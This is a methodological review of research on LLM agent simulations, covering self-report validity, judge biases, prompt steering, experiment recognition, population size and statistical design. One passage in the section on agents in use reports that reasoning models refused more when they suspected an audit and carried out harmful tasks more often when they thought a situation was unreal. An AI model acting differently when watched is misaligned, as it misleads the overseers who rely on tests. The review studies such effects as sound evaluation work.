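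Judges' preference for a particular style can also make self-reports look valid. Suppose a model's self-description reflects only how far the model has adopted that style (variance 1), plus random error (variance 0.25). The self-description contains no information about quality, yet it correlates with a judge's rating (variance 2.25) at 1/√(1.25 × 2.25) = 0.60.

Contreras's results for responsiveness resemble this example. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human raters'. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The correlation with judges' ratings did not disappear when Contreras controlled for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies. It may arise because developers train both the judges and the models they rate towards a similar idea of how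 a helpful assistant sounds.

The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. If a single property explained all three sets of scores, self-reports and people's ratings should correlate at 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31 or more. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but chance could explain the gap. An earlier version of the analysis had seemed to rule out a single property, but Contreras then found that some items in the factor scores were scored in the wrong direction, and correcting them weakened the result.

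The evidence for a length bias is firmer. AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges seem to treat verbosity as almost the same thing as length, while people also consider whether the extra text was useful or wanted.

People's ratings can't settle every question either. When an agent says it has paid a supplier, neither a person nor an AI judge can tell from the message whether it did. Emergence World handled this well by checking suspicious statements against account balances. Researchers should use logs, where they exist, to verify what agents say they have achieved, and use ratings only for qualities that logs don't record, such as empathy.

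### Better questions for agents

The best defence of self-reports is that researchers have asked the wrong questions. A general statement about caution covers thousands of situations, and a model may be careful with medical questions and careless with money. Answering a rating scale is also an unusual task, and models may respond to it differently than they do to other tasks. On this view, researchers should ask narrow questions, framed as realistic scenarios, in the same context as the behaviour they want to predict.

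Some evidence suggests that self-reports predict behaviour better when the questions are narrow. Survey answers about a specific topic predicted agreement in conversations about that topic. In Contreras's data, the correlation for guardedness rose from −0.14 to 0.35 when the analysis included only the four requests designed to elicit caution. But the correlation for responsiveness fell from 0.18 to −0.42 on the same requests. Each model had only six to nine human ratings on these requests, so both changes could be noise.

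The case for scenarios is weaker. Contreras's scenarios and rating statements covered the same 12 topics, but models' scores on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation of −0.07), so at least one format must measure those topics poorly. It could be the rating statements, since Contreras compared only those with behaviour. Contreras also cites earlier research in which scenarios narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour but did not close it.

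None of these studies properly tested the third suggestion. In a simulated market, a researcher could ask a saved copy of an agent whether it would check a particular seller's record before paying, and then see what the original does. The method would be useful if the answers predicted the decisions, although answering such a specific question is almost the same as practising the behaviour. It would be most valuable for actions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, but the answers would also be hardest to validate in those cases.

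### What would settle the matter

A decisive study would give the same agents general statements, scenarios and questions in context, and compare the answers to each with the same behaviour. It would need more models than Contreras had, because detecting a true correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 independent models by the standard formula. A study of populations that run on a single model would instead need many agents with different personas. To show that the survey adds information, the researchers would have to check whether the answers predict behaviour better than the persona descriptions in the prompts do.

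It would also need more reliable ratings. People's verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31 with about 37 ratings per model. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 8,000 instead of 906 for 25 models, spread over new requests as well as new raters. That would raise the ceiling on the correlation from 0.56 to 0.89.

If the questions in context predicted behaviour but the other two did not, the problem would be how researchers have been asking. If none of the three predicted behaviour, even with reliable ratings and logs, there would be little reason to use self-reports as evidence of what agents do.

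## Whether agents recognise the experiment and prompts fix the result

Researchers who check self-reports against behaviour assume that the behaviour in their experiment is typical of the agent. This assumption may be wrong if the prompt told the agent what to do, or if the agent worked out what the researchers were looking for.

Psychologists know three versions of this problem from experiments with people. Participants may act on cues about the result the researcher expects (demand characteristics). They may behave differently because they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). They may also try to make a good impression (social desirability bias), which affects questionnaires too. Language models add a fourth problem, because their training data probably includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results. Researchers can recruit people who have never heard of such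 an experiment, but they would struggle to find a capable model whose training data didn't include it.

Suppose an agent reads in its prompt that ten other agents chose option A, and then chooses A too. The choice alone doesn't show whether the agent treated the other choices as evidence, guessed that the researcher wanted to see conformity, or reproduced the result of a conformity experiment from its training data.

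### The PIMMUR audit

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined how common these problems are. They selected 42 papers from 2023 to 2025 that simulated human collective behaviour with language models and excluded eight whose simulation frameworks they couldn't access. Two researchers independently coded the other 34 against six principles and resolved disagreements by consensus.

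| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different traits or backgrounds | Agents differ only in name |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents say or do | The researcher writes the peers' choices into the prompt |
| Memory | Agents retain and update what they have learned | Each agent only rewords the last message |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't direct agents towards the expected result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias |
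| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment |
| Realism | Researchers check claims about people against human data | They compare the results only with a mathematical model |

Three of the 34 studies met all six principles, including the one on the simulated town of Smallville. The other 31 (91.2%, though the paper gives 90.7%) broke at least one. Their results aren't necessarily wrong, because Zhou and colleagues consider the principles necessary only for claims about people and accept that simpler simulations can be useful for studying mechanisms.

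In a test for recognition, five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B) were shown the prompts from each study, then asked to infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon. Human annotators judged whether each answer named the phenomenon and described how it works. The models succeeded in 47.6% of the 170 combinations of model and study.

The question told the model that the user was studying a social phenomenon and asked whether the prompt replicated a social experiment. This hint made the experiment easier to identify than it would be in the middle of a task. The 47.6% is therefore better read as the share of cases in which models could recognise the experiment when given a hint than as the share in which they would notice it unprompted.

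To assess minimal control, the same five models read each study's prompt and expected result, and judged whether the prompt steered agents towards that result. They flagged 65.3% of the prompts. This figure is probably too high, because the models often flagged personality descriptions that the human coders considered legitimate. The human coders, who made the final classification, found violations in 16 of the 34 studies (47%).

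### What changed in five reproductions

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five experiments, first with the original design and then with one that followed their principles.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | Share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
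| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Herd effect | Agents discussed a question with peers instead of reading how many chose each answer | Agents adopted their peers' answer less often, and in some settings the effect vanished |
| Network growth | Agents chose friends after conversations instead of reading how many friends each agent had | Fit to the expected pattern rose from R² = 0.56 to 0.93 |

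Zhou and colleagues conclude that reported collective effects often vanish or reverse under their principles, but the table supports a more limited conclusion. The herd effect vanished only in some settings, and the fake news and balance effects became weaker. Messages in the telephone game were no longer passed on accurately, as they had been in the original chains, so the distortion the game is known for became stronger. The expected power law in the network, in which a few agents have very many friends and most have few, also became stronger, and the new design came closer to data from Twitter.

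The fake news experiment is the clearest case of a prompt fixing the result. Thirty GPT-3.5 agents talked to one another for 20 rounds, and the two versions differed only in the instruction about confirmation bias. The gap between their results persisted when the researchers changed five other words in each version. The instruction therefore accounted for about 23 of the 56 percentage points. This does not show whether the agents recognised the experiment, because an agent can follow an instruction to be biased without knowing what the experiment is for.

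The balance experiment is based on the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, in which friends tend to share friends and enemies. Three agents are balanced if all are friends or if two friends have a common enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the experiment's original design, the prompt listed every relationship, and agents often cited Heider's theory when explaining their decisions. This is stronger evidence of recognition than the recognition test, because nobody had asked the agents to identify the experiment.

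But the new design also withheld information. Suppose A likes B, and B dislikes C. Balance requires A to dislike C, but an agent that doesn't know how B feels about C has no reason to do so. Agents in the new design had to work out B's feelings from five rounds of conversation. The researchers also gave the agents personalities and measured relationships differently, using software that classified each agent's descriptions of the others as positive or negative. The fall from 60.7% to 34.4% could therefore have occurred even if no agent had recognised the theory. To isolate recognition, researchers would need to give agents the full list of relationships in unfamiliar terms, for example as three ports that accept or refuse one another's ships.

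The five models in the recognition test also did not include Llama 3 70B, which ran the balance agents, or GPT-4o mini, which ran the herd agents.

### Emergence or recall

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the same problem for the naming game, in which randomly paired agents came to agree on a single name. They argue that agents working out a convention would make the same choices as agents repeating what their training data contained about such games, so an experimenter who sees only the choices can't tell which is happening.

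Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, to show that models know the game. The researchers asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting how the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options would help, since models could still infer the structure from the payoffs. They suggest inventing a new game, but acknowledge that it would be hard to find one from which we could also learn something about people.

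*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the researchers who ran the naming game, reports that when models were asked how many opponents they had, they always answered one. The advice to repeat a successful choice makes sense with one partner but can prevent a population from agreeing. If agents A and B match on Q, C and D match on M, and all four keep repeating those choices, A and C will never match. To reach agreement, the agents must therefore have adapted to later partners.

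Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that small committed minorities overturned established conventions, and that some Llama 3.1 70B populations switched conventions with no committed agents. Agents following a script that ends in stable agreement would not switch in either case. They concede that recall may be a serious problem in other games. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player offers a share of a sum and the other accepts or rejects it, most models' explanations cited published research as the basis for their choices.

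The reply is convincing against the idea that agents recalled a particular outcome, but weaker against the idea that they recalled a general rule, such as choosing whatever has worked most often lately. Agents following that rule would also adapt to new partners and give way to a persistent minority. Even if every agent learned its rule from a textbook, they would still have reached agreement by interacting. Recalling a rule would therefore undermine the claim that agents form conventions for the same reasons as people, but not the claim that a population can reach agreement without central control.

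A later experiment by Bin Tareaf shows that a shared cue can matter too. In his version of the game, every agent originally saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached a convention in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth failed in one of three runs. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents had agreed quickly because they shared preferences among the names, and that they negotiated more once the shuffling disrupted these preferences.

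### Does recognition change behaviour?

Both sides in this dispute asked models what they understood about the game. A model's answers may have little to do with how it acts during an experiment, so researchers can learn more by changing how recognisable the experiment is and observing what the agents do.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, took this approach with several classic experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. In Asch's study, people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and about a third of people's answers follow the group. In Bose's version, an agent read the wrong answers of five scripted peers before giving its own. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or presented the task as routine. The task used either the textbook lines or an invented equivalent with strings of symbols.

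| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Naming the experiment had a clear effect on gpt-oss-120B's behaviour. In some answers, the model stated the correct line but then followed the group. Naming the experiment hardly affected the two Llama models, so a label that changes one model's behaviour may not change another's.

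The label might have worked as an instruction, however, since an agent could read "conformity experiment" as a hint to conform. Bose proposes a test with a wrong label, in which the agent is told that a line-judging task is a study of some unrelated bias, but has not yet run it. If the agent still conforms, the word "conformity" can't be the reason. Bose also did not check whether the models recognised the experiment without the label. If gpt-oss-120B did recognise it, recognition alone was not enough to make it conform.

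Naming an effect in the prompt doesn't always produce it. Another of the experiments tested the sunk cost effect, which is people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The effect was essentially absent in gpt-oss-120B whether or not the prompt named it.

The invented tasks help separate recall of specific material from a more general response. When the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols. One would expect this gap if the model were recalling the textbook version. For gpt-oss-120B, conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so its response depended much less on familiar content.

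Researchers also need to rule out ordinary sensitivity to wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They described the agents' strategic persona either in prose or as a bullet list with the same meaning. Cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list, although the game was equally recognisable in both formats. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

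Researchers should therefore write several versions of both the familiar and the disguised prompt, then check whether the two sets differ by more than the versions within each set do. If five familiar prompts produce cooperation rates of 60% to 70% and five disguised ones produce 20% to 30%, recognition is a plausible explanation. If both sets range from 10% to 90%, wording could explain any difference between two of the prompts.

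### Changing the payoffs

Disguising a game may fail if the model still recognises its structure. Researchers can instead change the payoffs so that the famous result is no longer profitable. In the usual ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the second rejects the offer, and people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf created a version with 100 points in which the second player receives 40 for rejecting. An agent that follows the payoffs should reject anything below 40, while one that reproduces the human pattern should accept offers of 33 or 37.

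Bin Tareaf tested 12 models with fixed offers from 10 to 50 points. Only a version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the study trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is consistent with recalling the human pattern. Most of the others fitted neither explanation. For example, Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40.

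A model's failure to follow the new payoffs is therefore poor evidence that it is recalling the famous result, unless its choices also match that result. The test is more informative with models that can reliably work out which option pays more. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Agents in use

Recall is a serious problem when agents stand in for people, because a model that repeats published findings adds no new evidence about human behaviour. It is less of a problem for the operator of a real system, because the agents will have the same knowledge in use. But if trading agents cooperate because they recognise a textbook dilemma, the operator needs to know whether they will also recognise it in a real market, where nobody lists the payoffs.

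The standard for prompts also depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know whether confirmation bias emerges should remove any instruction to show it. An operator should keep every instruction that the agents will have when deployed, because a test with a neutral prompt would measure a different system.

The operator's main concern is whether agents behave the same way in tests as they do in use. Bose cites research in which reasoning models refused more requests when they thought a prompt was an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they thought the situation wasn't real. A test can therefore make agents look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

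To check whether agents act differently when they think they are being tested, an operator could reconstruct situations from the logs of a working system, stopping just before an agent made a decision, and give them to copies of that agent. Half the copies would also be told that this is a test. If 95% of those copies verify a payment and only 80% of the others do, being told has changed their behaviour. If the rates are equal, both groups may still have assumed they were being tested, so the operator should also compare the behaviour of the copies that weren't told with that of the original agents in the same situations.

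## Whether findings from a few agents or a few runs hold for a population

Agents that behave the same way in tests and in use may still produce different results in larger numbers. A researcher might test eight agents when the operator plans to run thousands. Often, researchers also run a simulation only a few times and count each agent as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

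### How group size changes what agents agree on

Flint and colleagues varied the number of agents in the naming game, where randomly paired agents earn points by choosing the same word. They released the study in October 2025 and later published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each population ran on one of four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Llama 3.1 70B) and chose between two words, such as "her" and "his". The researchers tested eleven such pairs and ran most combinations of model, pair and population size 1,000 times.

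Prompting a model for every choice would be too expensive in a population of thousands. But an agent's choice in this game depends only on its last few interactions, so the researchers could list every possible history (1,365 for a memory of five interactions) and store the model's probability of choosing each word after it. The simulation then drew each choice from the stored probabilities, which let them study populations of up to a million agents.

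The shortcut appears accurate. In one check, the stored probabilities differed significantly from the frequencies in generated text for 4 of 64 histories, and chance alone would produce about three. Results for whole populations also matched those from direct prompting in the three cases the researchers compared. The method wouldn't work for agents that hold long conversations, because they have too many possible histories to list.

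In populations of 24 agents, interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed a few, and created preferences where individual agents had none. For the pair "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same preferences in all four models, but populations of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B tended to settle on "her", and populations of the other two models on "his".

Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs ended on "African" in the smallest of four populations, rising to 72%, 98% and 100% as size increased. The size at which every run ended on the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also change the favoured word. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

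A simplified example shows why chance matters less in larger populations. Suppose each agent's first choice is equally likely to be "her" or "his", and the population settles on "her" whenever more than 47% of first choices are "her". With 24 agents, this happens in 58% of runs. With 1,000 agents, the share of first choices that are "her" is usually close to half, so the population settles on "her" in about 97% of runs. With 10,000, it does so in virtually every run.

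For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation that has no randomness. If xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i moves to history k after meeting one with history j, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave history k, and the second counts agents that arrive at it. Populations that start from the same point always follow the same path. The researchers then tested whether full agreement on each word is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For GPT-4o, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs, so the starting point determined which word the population settled on. For Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable. Small populations of these agents could still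 agree, but large ones increasingly failed to.

In the university's August 2026 announcement of the study, Shamim Quadir notes that "bias" means a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group chooses, not a departure from human values. The agents in each population were identical and met at random, so populations that mix different models or interact through a fixed network might have different thresholds. But testing a single group size clearly isn't enough to show how populations behave, even on a task this simple.

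### Predicting what will fail at scale

Running thousands of agents is expensive, so it would help to predict which results will survive. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose doing this by separating how often a social mechanism reaches an agent from how the agent responds. For a population of N agents,

effect = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

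Here qⱼ is the share of decisions that information of type j reaches, and Δⱼ is how much it changes those decisions. Suppose gossip about a cheat reaches 75% of the relevant decisions and makes agents 60 percentage points less likely to give the cheat anything in those decisions. The overall effect is 0.75 × 60 = 45 percentage points. If gossip reaches only 1.3% of decisions, the effect is less than 1 point, even though agents respond to it as before.

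In a simulation where agents followed fixed rules and each victim told four others, coverage fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew a hundredfold. When a public record replaced private messages, coverage stayed near 93% and the effect hardly changed. Cooperation based on returning favours also collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40 agents, because randomly paired agents no longer met the same partner often enough. It survived at up to 100,000 agents when each had a fixed set of neighbours.

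Wu and Xiao predicted that gossip fails at a population size proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts. Doubling either should double the population that gossip can support. A first test, in which agents could store only 20 reports, did not confirm this. The results of a second test, with unlimited memory and a different definition of failure, closely matched the prediction.

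Among language-model agents, whether population size matters can depend on how information is worded. In a game where agents decided whether to give to a partner, Wu and Xiao varied the number of complaints about the partner and the stated size of the population. When the prompt gave only the number of complaints, they detected no additional effect of population size. When it also gave the percentage, size mattered in both model families they tested. Five complaints are 12.5% of a population of 40 but 0.5% of a population of 1,000, so a reputation system that displays percentages may influence agents less as the population grows.

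Wu and Xiao also ran a full simulation with language-model agents and one programmed cheat. Agents withheld donations as punishment ten times in a group of eight, but in a group of 64 they had the information in none of 945 decisions. This supports the method, but it compares only two group sizes, and most of the scaling results come from rule-based agents. The method also predicted the shape of a change better than the population size at which it happened. For one published model, it predicted collapse at less than half the size at which collapse actually occurred.

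### When a harmful minority grows with the population

Researchers who vary the population size must also decide whether to keep the number of agents with special roles, such as harmful agents, constant or keep their share constant. The two choices can suggest opposite conclusions. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the number and the share of harmful agents in a simulated financial market with 100 to 2,000 agents, where the harmful agents spread false information to push up a price. They counted a run as a collapse if the information spread widely and the market suffered a severe price distortion or a shortage of liquidity (the capacity to trade without moving the price much). They ran each condition 12 times.

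In a market of 100 agents, half the runs collapsed when 4.7% of agents, or about five, were harmful. In a market of 2,000, half collapsed at 2.2%, or 44 agents. An operator who concluded from the smaller market that a 4% share was tolerable would allow 80 harmful agents in the larger one, nearly twice the number at which half the runs collapsed. But five harmful agents did less damage in a larger market than in a smaller one, so whether larger markets are safer depends on whether the number or the share of harmful agents stays constant.

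Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the harmful share needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents more inclined to follow others had no clear effect.

WolfSociety is weaker evidence about language models than about markets of this kind, because fixed rules controlled most of its agents and only a few ran on a language model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the share of manipulating agents needed for collapse still fell as the population grew. Fake trading volume, another form of manipulation, never caused a collapse at the shares they tested.

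### Which sizes to test

These studies suggest testing population sizes that increase by a roughly constant ratio and continue past the planned size. For a planned system of 200 agents, a researcher could test 2, 6, 20, 60, 200 and 600. Evenly spaced sizes such as 100, 200 and 300 would miss changes like the reversal at six agents or the collapse of cooperation between 20 and 40. If two neighbouring sizes give different results, the researcher should test sizes between them. If some agents are harmful or have another special role, the researcher should vary both their number and their share of the population.

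If prompting every agent in the largest populations is too expensive, researchers can use stored probabilities or rule-based agents instead, provided they compare these substitutes with prompted agents in smaller populations. Getting the same result at two population sizes doesn't guarantee it at a third. Some Llama populations, for example, agreed reliably until they grew past a certain size.

### Why agents that have talked are not separate observations

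A large population does not make up for a small number of runs. Suppose one of eight agents on a budget committee happens to make a strong case for green spaces in the second round. The others repeat it, and by the end all eight give green spaces more money. Their choices all follow from one agent's chance argument, so a researcher should count them as one independent observation. Counting them as eight is an error that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication in 1984.

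The size of the problem depends on the within-run correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. If agents in a run are no more alike than agents from different runs, ρ is 0. If all agents in a run have the same score, it is 1. With m agents in each run, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

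design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten runs of eight agents, with a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same run, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 80 agents therefore provide about as much information as 80/4.5, or 18, independent observations. Treating the agents as independent makes the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, too small by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1. A test that should produce a false positive 5% of the time would then do so about 36% of the time.

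Adding agents to each run provides little extra information. With 800 agents per run instead of 8, the ten runs would be equivalent to 20 independent observations. Doubling the number of runs to 20, with eight agents each, would raise the total to about 36. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, the first 30 agents could largely determine what the other 690 recommended, so for some purposes one world was close to a single observation.

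### Identical copies before and after conversation

Zheng and colleagues designed their budget experiment, SocCogEval, to test whether copies of a model remain interchangeable after they interact. The eight copies differed at the start only in their private briefs. The personality questionnaire was unrelated to the budget, so a change in its scores would suggest that conversation had affected more than the agents' views on the budget. It is doubtful that such a questionnaire measures personality in a model, but here it only has to detect a change in how the agents respond.

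A repeat of the experiment used a second scenario, in which a company divides $5 million among areas such as automation, staff training and employee support. The table shows how far the questionnaire scores moved, in points summed over the five traits and averaged over all agents in each condition.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Community grants | Company budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
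| Briefs and solitary writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation only | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Zheng and colleagues focus on the difference between the first and third rows, because agents in both had the same briefs and only the first group talked. Conversation added 0.92 points in the grants scenario and 0.91 in the company scenario, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. The measured difference depends on the choice of control, since agents in the first row moved only 0.49 and 0.65 points more than agents that had neither briefs nor conversation.

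The two scenarios produced changes of similar size but in different traits. Relative to the briefs-only control, agents that discussed grants rose in extraversion and neuroticism, while those that discussed the company budget fell in agreeableness and openness. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conversation shifts agents towards any particular personality.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as one observation, but a change in the average only shows that conversation affects agents, not that agents in the same run change together. After conversation, the estimated within-run correlations on this measure were close to zero (−0.08 and 0.03). The highest estimate, 0.13, came from agents that had never talked, so it is probably noise.

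The low values have two possible reasons. The score adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so it can't show whether agents moved the same way. The agents also talked only within groups of four, so the two halves of a run shared no conversations. Other measures, such as the overlap in wording between agents' statements, did show agents in a group becoming more alike.

Researchers should treat the run as the unit of analysis, counting each run as one observation. They can't know in advance how strongly agents in the same run are correlated, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of that correlation. Averaging the agents in each run and comparing the averages is valid whatever the correlation is, as long as the runs are independent.

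### How many runs a test needs

Zheng and colleagues compared run averages with an exact permutation test. The grants scenario had eight runs with conversation and five without. If conversation made no difference, all 1,287 ways of assigning the "conversation" label to eight of the 13 runs would be equally likely. Every conversation run had a higher average than every control, and no other assignment gives a difference as large in either direction, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the company scenario it was 0.0039.

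A permutation test can't produce a p-value below a minimum set by the number of runs. With three runs in each condition, there are 20 ways to assign the condition labels to the six runs. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, because swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction.

| Runs in the two conditions | Possible assignments | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
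|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 0.0008 |

Zheng and colleagues also ran a version without the software that extracts memories from conversations, with three runs in each condition. In the grants scenario, treating each of the 24 agents per condition as a separate observation gave a p-value of about 0.00000006. Treating each run as one observation gave 0.10, which is the lowest p-value this test can produce with three runs per condition, so the result could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

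### Conversation or just more text

The solitary-writing condition helps separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of producing a lot of text. Compared with briefs alone, solitary writing added 0.69 points in the grants scenario and 0.71 in the company scenario, about three quarters of the shift that Zheng and colleagues found with conversation.

The remaining differences between conversation and solitary writing, 0.23 and 0.20 points, were not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Conversation may have an additional effect, but five solitary runs are too few to tell. Given how much the run averages varied, detecting differences of this size with 80% power would take roughly 18 runs per condition in the grants scenario and 43 in the company scenario. The control is also imperfect because the researchers matched the number of model calls but not the amount of text.

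The effect of conversation, compared with briefs alone, also varied between models. In further tests with eight conversation runs and five controls, the effect was significant in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini, and in one for Llama-4-Scout. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 0.11 points in one scenario and almost zero in the other. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random even without conversation, so its results were uninformative.

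### What repeated runs leave untested

Repeating a run with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) shows how much results vary under one set-up, but not how they would change with another prompt. Ye and colleagues ran every condition 30 times, treating each run as one observation, and found that rewriting a persona from prose to a list could cut cooperation by 76 percentage points. Thirty runs of the prose version alone would have given a precise estimate for that version without revealing the difference.

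The design effect applies here too. If the correlation between runs that use the same prompt is 0.9, then 30 runs of each of two prompts provide as much information about prompts in general as 60 / (1 + 29 × 0.9), or about two, independent observations. A more efficient design is to write 30 versions of the prompt and use each once in every condition. This takes no more runs than repeating one prompt 30 times, and it tests whether the difference between conditions holds when the prompt is reworded.

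Ye and colleagues call for such robustness audits before researchers base scientific claims on simulations. They found that some choices matter much more than others. Describing the prisoner's dilemma in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the prompt displayed past rounds usually shifted it by less than 10 percentage points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened their tendency to interact with like-minded agents. Changing how much the agents remembered or how often they were active had no significant effect.

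An audit also has to identify which changes should affect the result. In the social network, like-minded agents interacted more when the initial network already contained more links between them. This dependence limits where a claim applies, but it isn't a fault in the simulation. If a claim depends on whether a persona is written as prose or as a list, the result may come from the implementation rather than the social process.

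### An analysis protocol

The evidence supports the following procedure for an experiment on an agent population.

1. Choose one primary metric, the number of runs and the rules for excluding a run before seeing any results, and register these choices publicly. Zheng and colleagues name the questionnaire as their primary measure, but they did not preregister it. With three independent measures and no real effects, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 14%.
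2. Include a control without interaction and another with solitary writing. Give both the same briefs and tests as the interacting agents.
3. Repeat the whole simulation from the beginning, and run the conditions side by side. Wu and Xiao found that agents' rate of giving rose from about 60% to 93% within days although the model's name had not changed. If all the controls had run in the first week and all the other runs in the second, this change would have looked like an effect of the experiment.
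4. Calculate one score per run, compare the conditions using those scores, and publish all of them. At least four runs per condition are necessary for a two-sided permutation test to reach 0.05, and small effects need many more.
5. Repeat the comparison at several population sizes, with several models and with reworded prompts. Record the exact version of each model. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, the DeepSeek runs with and without conversation used different model identifiers, so the version could explain part of the difference.
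6. Report every run, including those that crashed or never reached an outcome. If Flint and colleagues had dropped populations that failed to agree, they would have hidden the most important change in large Llama populations.

The main objection to such a protocol is the amount of computing it needs. Testing three models, five prompts, four population sizes and three conditions, with ten runs of each combination, would require 1,800 runs. Zheng and colleagues' 56 main runs, 40 of which included conversation, took about 90 hours of processing on specialised chips with populations of only eight agents.

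Ye and colleagues argue that the extent of the audit should match the claim. A researcher who is only suggesting a hypothesis needs to show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. A researcher who claims to explain why cooperation emerges needs to vary anything else that could explain it, such as the personas and the description of the game. Advice on policy needs the most extensive audit. A researcher who can test only one model and one group size can still publish the result, but should describe it as a finding about that model at that size.

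## Whether human behaviour is the right standard of comparison

Suppose a simulated town of agents splits into two political camps in every run, across several models and many prompts. The result is stable, but what it means depends on what the researchers compare it with.

### Three standards

Researchers can compare the agents with human data, such as survey answers, social network records or experimental results. Any claim about how people behave needs this comparison.

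Researchers can also compare the agents with a theoretical model. For example, game theory predicts what a self-interested player will do, and Thomas Schelling's 1971 model shows how simple rules about neighbours can produce a segregated city. This standard suits claims about mechanisms. *SocioVerse2* (2026) builds each of several classic models twice, once with the original rules and once with language-model agents that see the same information and choose from the same actions. It uses the agreement between separate runs of the rule-based model as the target, since the agents can hardly match that model more closely than its own runs match each other.

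People often depart from the predictions of rational choice theory, so a model's agreement with those predictions is weak evidence that it behaves like people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that language models frequently follow these predictions more closely than people do.

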